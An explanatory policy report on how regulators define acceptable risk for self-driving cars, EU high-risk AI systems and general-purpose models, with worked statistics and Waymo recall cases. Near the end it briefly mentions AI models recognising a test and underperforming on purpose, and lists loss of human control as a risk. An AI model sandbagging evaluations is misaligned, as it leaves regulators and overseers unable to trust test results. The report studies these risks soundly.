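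The US government has no standard yet for how well a self-driving vehicle must drive. The US Department of Transportation promised the first ones on 3 September 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the car safety regulator NHTSA, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said the aim was that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The court demanded something close to this in the *Chrysler* case, under the same statute NHTSA is using now. NHTSA plans to name the driving skills that matter and find a repeatable test for each. It is also removing rules written for human drivers, and in June it proposed no longer requiring a brake pedal in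 driverless vehicles.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The maker of a self-driving car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case. The DMV can then limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather.

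To grant a permit for commercial use, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington points out in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) that the rules never define the term. As under the 1966 car safety law, officials must decide which risks are too high, and companies have little idea in advance what they will decide.

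| Rule | Position in 2026 | Level of safety | Who judges it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Draft published 17 June | Equivalent to careful and competent drivers | Secretary of State |
| United Nations | Adopted 24 June | At least that of a competent and careful driver | Manufacturer, which must justify its method |
| US federal | Promised 3 September | None yet for driving skill | Manufacturer |
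| California | Adopted 28 April | No "unreasonable risk" | State DMV |

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. This does not show that its true rate of fatal crashes is zero, because it may simply have been lucky. If crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is:

e^(−rn)

The upper 95% bound is the rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

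e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996 and r ≈ 3/n

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the figures that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a fleet with no deaths needs:

3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

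Fleets have since become much larger. In 2025 NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace it would reach 275 million in the spring of 2027. But the cars are driving these miles with passengers already on board and pedestrians nearby, so the results come too late to inform a decision on whether to release the cars.

One fatal crash raises the upper bound on the fleet's fatality rate from 3/n to about 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and increases the required distance to 435 million miles. If careful drivers have half the average fatality rate, showing that the fleet matches them takes 550 million miles without a death.

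Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner than fatal ones because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe by this measure. However, a car that avoids minor collisions well may still be bad at avoiding the rare, high-speed ones that kill people.

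California's 100,000 test miles are far too few for either purpose. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 2,750 times the human rate. The requirement can expose an obviously bad driver, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

Software updates cause a further problem, because the formula assumes the same driver throughout. An update changes the driver, so on a strict view *n* goes back to zero. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every month. Each version covers about 8.7 million miles, and even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound is about 34 deaths per 100 million miles, or 32 times the human rate.

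Few engineers would discard all the miles driven on earlier software. They would argue that most of the software is unchanged, and replay past situations in a simulator to check that the new version handles them at least as well. This is reasonable, but the case for safety then depends on that argument and the simulator as well as the miles. California takes a middle course for some changes by requiring a modified permit when a company alters any of seven listed features, such as the level of automation. According to Covington, the modified permit brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

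### Waymo's crash record

The crash figures that the Department for Transport cites are very favourable to self-driving vehicles. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with no human at the wheel. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. There were also 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcycles.

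A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. The method had passed peer review, but Waymo supplied the data, and reviewers can assess whether a comparison is fair without being able to check a company's logs. Outsiders can partly check the crash counts because federal rules require companies to report crashes to NHTSA.

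The department gave no margins of error for these results, which matters because serious crashes are rare. For example, if a fleet had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, that would be a reduction of 85%. But with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction would run from about 44% to 98%. The fleet would almost certainly be safer than the human drivers, but how much safer would be unclear.

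A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to conclude much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.62 deaths over that distance, so an equally dangerous self-driving fleet would have a 54% chance of causing none.

These results may not carry over to other companies, as the department warned. Tesla, for example, wants to launch a robotaxi without traditional controls, and Waymo's miles don't show how safely that vehicle will drive.

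Critics have three main objections to these comparisons, the first of which concerns the choice of human benchmark. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argues in its comments on draft European rules that the benchmark should use recent data from the area where the vehicles will operate. It gives the example of automated valet parking, where a comparison with decades-old national figures could make roads more dangerous. Old figures are easier to beat because driving has become safer. The British draft similarly calls for local data, and for data on drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

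Another objection is that robotaxis drive in easier conditions. A company chooses where its cars operate and can keep them off the road in a storm, while the national crash rate for human drivers includes driving on icy country roads at night. Avoiding freeways, however, can bias the comparison against robotaxis, because freeways are among the safest roads per mile. The usual remedy is to compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road, though this cannot correct for every difference.

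Human crash records are incomplete because many drivers never report minor crashes, so a raw comparison favours human drivers. If people have four minor crashes per million miles but report only two, a robotaxi with three looks 50% worse than human drivers when it is actually 25% better. Researchers can raise the human figure to compensate, but raising it too far favours the robotaxi. Serious injuries are a more reliable basis for comparison because fewer go unreported.

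None of these objections seems large enough to overturn the central finding. The benchmark would have to overstate human crashes nearly sevenfold for Waymo's true rate of serious crashes to equal the human rate. Even if careful drivers crash half as often as average drivers, an 85% reduction relative to average drivers is still a 70% reduction relative to careful ones. A stronger reason for doubt is that the results end in January 2025 and may not apply to the software and roads of late 2026.

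### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. In 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October and reasoned that, because Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, it had very probably done the same thing before.

Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

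The update does not seem to have solved the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The NTSB says the second involved a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query* in the online case registry The Machine Record. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

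Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from this fault, so a study of crash rates would not have detected it, even though the cars were repeatedly breaking a rule meant to protect children. Depending on chance, such a fault can go on for years without hurting anyone or kill a child in its first week. The case supports the British decision to judge behaviour as well as crashes. It also shows how hard it is to confirm that an update has worked, even for one well-defined fault that investigators are watching.

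### One driver in thousands of cars

Human drivers make mistakes separately, so one who misjudges a junction in Phoenix has no effect on how anyone drives in Atlanta. When self-driving cars share software, a fault in it can appear in every car at once.

California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they entered closed lanes, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then filed two recalls in November 2026, one for the closed lanes and another for the way its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, though another report gave 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

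If an update introduces a fault that causes one serious crash every 100,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have 20 such crashes in the first week. Shared faults also violate the 3/n formula's assumption that crashes are independent. For example, a fleet may drive 275 million miles without a death and then encounter a new kind of roadworks that every car mishandles in the same way.

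Shared software also has a major advantage because a company can correct every car at once. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars' response to traffic officers on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Nobody can correct a bad habit in millions of human drivers that quickly. However, Waymo was still working on a remedy for how its cars respond to closed freeway lanes. Earlier in the year, it had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

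### Risk moved from one group to another

Average safety can also improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 40 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by half. Unlike the passengers, the pedestrians would not have chosen that risk.

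The British draft partly addresses this. The Department for Transport says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but under the draft's sixth principle, vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. A small increase for pedestrians might therefore be acceptable if everyone else gained enough. Waymo's published results suggest that pedestrians instead benefit most, with the largest reduction in injury crashes. But a figure for all pedestrians may hide a problem with children, who are shorter and less predictable than adults.

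On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

One crash cannot show whether Waymo hits children more or less often than human drivers do. It does raise the question of whether a careful driver who saw a school, children and double-parked cars would have been going slowly enough to stop, and the answer matters for deciding what standard to set.

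### An average driver or a careful one

In their review of the law, the Law Commissions of Britain considered requiring self-driving vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When a later government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

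The argument for using the average human driver as the standard is that any improvement saves lives. If regulators hold back a car that is 20% safer than the drivers it would replace, some of those drivers will cause deaths that the car would have prevented. The British government makes a similar argument against setting the standard higher than a "careful and competent" driver, saying that a higher standard would delay the benefits.

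But the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whom self-driving cars may not replace. If robotaxis mostly take passengers from sober taxi drivers, cars that are slightly safer than the average driver could make the roads more dangerous. The Act's second aim, that road safety be better than it would otherwise have been, covers this possibility and is a more demanding comparison with the status quo than one between two averages.

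Public opinion also matters. In workshops that the department commissioned, people were more willing to accept the careful and competent standard once they understood that it was higher than average. A separate survey by DG Cities found that exceeding this standard could significantly increase support for self-driving vehicles.

The careful driver is the better standard, largely because a car that never gets drunk or tired may still not drive well. But governments can't supply a careful driver's death rate for the 3/n formula. They can estimate total miles driven and total deaths, but they do not record how many of those miles careful drivers covered. Britain can authorise vehicles without this rate by testing their behaviour. Monitoring them afterwards will be harder without it, because the Act requires the minister to report every year on the fleet's safety, and the department says this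 monitoring will assess whether the vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers.

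## EU rules for high-risk AI systems: acceptable residual risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes further than the US Senate bill by requiring someone to judge, before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, that the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the existing safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk. The Act gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable and leaves the decision mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

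### The steps in Article 9

Article 9 (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system exists. The provider first identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. It then estimates those risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, the provider must also evaluate any new risks that appear in data from actual use.

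The provider must next reduce the risks in a set order. It must first eliminate or reduce them through design as far as "technically feasible", then add controls for those that remain, and then give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. Unlike Britain's "reasonably practicable" test, this wording has no exception for grossly disproportionate costs, so on a literal reading the EU duty is stricter. But Article 9 also mentions an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, which may allow providers to take cost into account.

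The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is the quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants that a hiring tool rejects, and a threshold is the limit on it, such as 10%. Fixing both in advance prevents the provider from choosing a pass mark that its test results already meet, though it could still choose an easy one at the start.

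Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but does not specify who makes the judgement. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 2%.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a danger that no design change could reduce, even though such a danger may be the best reason not to sell the system.

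### The provider sets the level

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated general requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

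CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, are responsible for writing the AI Act's standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Lawmakers left it to this committee to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its draft standard for Article 9, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), specifies no acceptable levels and instead requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk.

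CEN and CENELEC's draft limits the provider's freedom to decide what residual risk is acceptable. The provider must have a policy for setting its criteria, apply them to each residual risk and to the overall risk, and keep a file of records. It must also take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. As in older industries, good practice offers little help with new hazards.

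An "objective" criterion can be measured, but the risk it allows may not be acceptable. For example, a company could decide that its hiring tool may wrongly reject qualified women up to 20 percentage points more often than qualified men. Two laboratories could agree on whether the tool meets that criterion without judging whether the gap is acceptable.

The European Commission could catch some of these problems when it reviews a standard. It says its checklist covers whether the standard's tests are reproducible and whether its wording leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". A standard that lets each provider choose its own limit seems hard to reconcile with the second criterion. The Commission may accept it anyway, because Article 9 requires a management process and not a fixed result.

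### Risk to people or risk to the organisation

The Commission asked for standards on risks to people. Adopting existing international AI standards would have saved years, but they mostly concern risks to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management based on ISO 31000, which defines risk from the organisation's point of view.

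The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, also found that both international standards focus on risk to the organisation.

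The difference matters if, for example, a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants. Few of them ever find out why they were rejected, so the company's risk of a lawsuit is small. A risk manager who follows the organisation's objectives might reasonably move on to something more urgent, while the applicants keep missing out on jobs. Companies have a fair argument for the international standards, because they sell worldwide and would prefer one management system to two. But a single system can cover both kinds of risk only if it accounts separately for harm to people outside the company.

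JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, took the Commission's side. Its draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and its scope excludes managing "risk faced by organizations". Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft takes its approach from product safety, and some of its definitions come from the medical device standard ISO 14971. One annex covers ISO 31000, for the many companies that already use it, and another covers setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

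### Late standards and later deadlines

The standards are well behind schedule. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for prEN 18228, gives February 2025 as the due date for the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), took comments from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

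A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, is further ahead, and the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists it as published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, and cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

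| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review notes that employment tools belong to the first group. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18228 on time, the Commission will have about eight months to review and cite it before the duties for those tools start. Companies will then have the rest of that period to adapt.

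Many systems will be exempt for longer. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without applying Article 9. The rule also discourages improvement, because a major redesign to fix a bias, for example, would trigger all the new requirements.

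To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let JTC 21 skip the final formal vote on a standard if the enquiry vote is positive. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, reports that they also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. According to CEN and CENELEC (2025), when a standard skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry go into its next version. The first version of prEN 18228 could therefore be published without changes even if someone raises a valid objection to how it treats acceptable risk.

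### A hiring tool with two error rates

Suppose a provider sells a tool that reads job applications and rejects the weaker ones. For the test, experienced recruiters first decide which applicants are qualified. The tool then wrongly rejects 10% of 1,000 qualified men and 16% of 1,000 qualified women. Before the test, the provider had set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between the two rates.

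The measured gap is 6 points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.16 × 0.84/1,000) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

The true gap probably lies between 3.1 and 8.9 points. The test gives strong evidence that the tool treats qualified women worse, but it does not show whether the gap exceeds the 5-point limit. The tool therefore fails if the provider must prove that the gap is within the limit, but stays on the market if an authority must prove that it is not. Testing about 8,600 people from each group would cut the margin of error to one point.

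A numerical threshold can therefore resolve many questions, provided that the rule also specifies the sample size and who has to prove what. Another team that repeated the test would usually reach the same verdict. Buyers could compare products, and the provider could check whether an update had widened the gap.

The number cannot settle which gap to measure. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of the men but only 300 of the women are qualified, perhaps because past employers trained more men. A different tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of unqualified ones, in both groups:

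Men selected = 450 + 50 = 500

Women selected = 270 + 70 = 340

The tool has the same error rates for men and women, but it selects 50% of the men and 34% of the women. If the provider adjusted it to select equal shares, the error rates would differ. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more for this job, because more testing can't determine it.

Measuring a gap between groups also requires knowing who belongs to each one. For ethnicity, religion or health, this means processing data that EU privacy law specially protects. The EU AI Act allows this for detecting and correcting bias when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. But the provider may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These protections for applicants are sensible, but they make replication harder, since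 an outside laboratory would need to assemble its own sample.

### Why gains for others do not cancel a rights violation

Suppose 10,000 qualified men and 2,000 qualified women apply through the tool each year. An old version wrongly rejects 12% of each group, while a new one wrongly rejects 8% of the men and 16% of the women.

| Version | Men wrongly rejected | Women wrongly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
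| Old | 1,200 | 240 | 1,440 |
| New | 800 | 320 | 1,120 |

The new version would do better on a benefit-risk test that counts only totals, because 320 fewer qualified people lose out overall, even though 80 more women do. With a heart valve, the same patient bears the risk and gets the benefit, whereas here more women lose out so that men can gain.

Under EU equality law, an employer cannot defend itself by citing the total. If an apparently neutral practice puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The old version makes this harder to show, as would any third version that helped men without harming women. If the tool marked women down because they were women, the employer would have almost no defence.

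Governments and employers may lawfully interfere with many rights if they have a good enough reason and go no further than necessary. Otherwise, the interference is a violation. The European Parliament and Council used this reasoning to justify a new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. They acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argued that it has a basis in law, respects the essence of those rights and is proportionate.

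The test requires weighing interests against each other, but also establishing whether a less harmful option existed and whether the person affected kept the core of the right. Multiplying probability by severity does not establish either. A provider can use error rates as evidence in a legal argument about discrimination, but keeping the error rate below its own limit does not make the discrimination lawful.

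An error rate measured for one employer can also hide a harm to society. If five employers use independent recruiters who each wrongly reject 16% of qualified women, a qualified woman who applies to all five has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If all five instead use the same tool, with the same 16% error rate, and it consistently misjudges the same applicants, her chance is 16%.

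### Should standards committees make value judgements?

The best argument for committees is that the work is technical. Lawmakers cannot write test procedures for every use of AI, and the companies that must follow a standard know what is workable. The European Commission makes this case, and adds that consumer, trade union, environmental and small business groups have representatives following JTC 21's work. The small business group chairs the working group responsible for prEN 18228. According to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

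Standards are also subject to outside checks. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object after the Commission cites it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the process and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The secrecy is hard to dispute, because the European Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and that the committee's online platform names only the national body that appointed each one. The lack of information about affiliations also weakens the questionnaire result, since an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients.

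The secrecy is more serious because EU judges have held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission maintains that this applies only to standards it has already cited, not to drafts or minutes. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman told the Commission's president, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues about transparency remained, given the standards' possible effect on fundamental rights. Some members of JTC 21 have also objected to the faster procedure. The law firm CMS reports that they warned it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

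The European Commission also has limited power over a standard's content. It says it may not interfere with the technical substance if the standard follows EU law and fits the Act's requirements. A choice between two kinds of equality in hiring could easily be treated as technical substance.

The critics are right that a private committee has no mandate to decide how much discrimination or injury the public should accept. But JTC 21 has largely declined to decide, which is arguably worse because it leaves the decision to the company that profits from the sale. The committee is well placed to define error rates, sample sizes and test methods, but lawmakers or a public authority should set the limits for particular uses, after an open debate. The Commission could possibly do this through "common specifications", which the Act lets it write when standards fall short, but in February 2026 it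 had no plans to do so.

### A public failure rate and a statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to separate the value judgement from the measurement. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ (delta), and the range of variation in the system's inputs, such as glare or dirt on a camera, that it must cope with, ε (epsilon). They compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die on the roads. The developer would then test the system statistically, and it would pass only if an upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ.

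The tests use two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA, which need no access to the system's internal workings. For software that detects pedestrians, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of images in which the software correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each image, all within the range ε.
3. Record the software's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy.
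4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and apply a mathematical transformation if they do not.
5. Use the curve to estimate the chance that an alteration causes a failure.
6. Average the results across images and add a margin for sampling error.

The proposal has advantages. The authority would have to state the acceptable failure rate publicly, and affected people could contest it. Another team could rerun the test to confirm or refute the certificate, and a developer could repeat it after each update. The proposal would also give the "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 a definite meaning, with a limit that the provider did not choose.

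Levy and Perl work through the example of an automatic emergency brake. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among hazards such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They acknowledge that full validation would require a real system in use.

The limit they chose shows how demanding the statistics can be. Their margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. At 99% confidence, the number of images *n* needed for a margin *t* is:

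n = ln(100)/(2t²)

Even if the estimated failure rate is practically zero, the margin itself must be no larger than δ. Treating the limit as one failure in a billion images gives:

n = 4.6/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to finish the test. A camera also takes many images an hour, so the true limit per image would probably have to be even lower. For a limit of 1 in 100, about 23,000 images could be enough. The method is much better suited to moderate failure rates than to the aviation figure in the example. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and could keep safe systems off the market.

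Relying on a bell curve is another weakness. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of 1,000 altered images will rarely contain anything beyond three or four. A check for normality mostly tests the part of the curve where there are data, so estimates of very rare failures assume that the rest has the same shape. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. That is encouraging for common failures, but an error of one percentage point would be ten million times larger than a one-in-a-billion limit.

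Language models are harder to certify. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the scores often failed the check for normality. The estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee does not hold without normality. The developer must then narrow the range of inputs or check every possible variation, which is not feasible for large models.

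The certificate would also not reflect the main problem with the hiring tool. The procedure starts with cases that the system gets right, so it would exclude the 16% of qualified women whom the tool wrongly rejects. A tool that rejected the same women every time, however they worded their applications, could look very reliable. Levy and Perl state that their method does not address fairness, unfamiliar kinds of input or deliberate attacks.

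An authority could still adopt the first stage without these tools. For hiring software, it could publish a limit on the gap in error rates between groups and require a direct count of errors in a large enough sample from each group. The mathematics would be simple, and the main difficulty would be agreeing on the limit and on who counts as qualified.

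## The EU code for general-purpose models: developers set the acceptable level

The maker of a hiring tool can test it on job applications. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is harder to test because people use it for everything from homework to computer security. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for these models, which the Digital Omnibus did not postpone. Developers of the most capable models must manage what the Act calls systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how. Under the code, a developer may release a model only after judging its systemic risk acceptable by criteria the developer has written.

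### Systemic risk under Article 3(65)

The definition in the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes in full, has four parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
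- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the companies and products that build on a model.

This describes societal risk much more fully than the US Senate bill's phrase "the risk posed to the public". But it contains no number, and its first part depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, which change over time. Suppose only the most advanced models can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Three years later, many cheap models may be able to do the same. On a literal reading, the risk is then no longer specific to the most advanced models, although the virus is just as dangerous.

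According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model comes under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can also designate models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

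RGPD's *Article 55* lists four duties for the developers of these models. They must evaluate each model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Article 9 requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, that requirement comes from the code rather than from Article 55.

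### Six steps to a release decision

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer goes through six steps:

1. Identify the risks. Every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as major accidents or damage to democracy, and write scenarios for each risk.
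2. Analyse them. The developer gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how its abilities could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
3. Define risk tiers. Each tier describes a level of model ability that corresponds to a level of risk.
4. Add a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
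6. Report the decision and the reasons for it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Developers may give the estimate in step 2 as a number, such as "1–2%", or in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Two developers could both call a disaster unlikely when one means a 1 in 20 chance and the other means 1 in 20,000.

The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might put a model in tier 1 if it can explain published hacking methods, tier 2 if it can break into an ordinary company's network, and tier 3 if it can shut down a well-defended power grid. The developer could still release a model that reached tier 2, but it would need the safeguards set for that tier in its own framework, the document describing how it manages these risks.

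CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. It argues that writing the criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting their tolerance to suit a release. This is a real benefit, but a developer can finalise its framework as late as two weeks before releasing the model, when it may already know most of the test results. It can also revise the framework later, as long as it records what changed and why.

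The code does not set the size of the safety margin either. If tier 2 starts at a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, one developer might add the tier 2 safeguards at 45% and another at 58%. The second developer's margin would give little protection if its testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability.

The AI Office receives the report by the time of release, but the code does not require the office to approve the model. If the office agrees, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one. The report must justify the decision in detail and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This second requirement is one of the best parts of the code because it gives officials something definite to check later. The public may see much less, since developers must publish a summary only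 "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What makes a model evaluation sound

The code requires a full evaluation to have three qualities. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

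A test of hacking ability could have any of these qualities without the others. If the answers were in the model's training data, the score lacks internal validity, even if every laboratory gets the same score. If the tasks involve toy networks with no defenders, an accurate score may be a poor measure of the model's ability to attack real companies. External validity is especially hard to achieve when a model can recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The code therefore requires developers to minimise the risk of this happening, and to put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as a likely attacker would.

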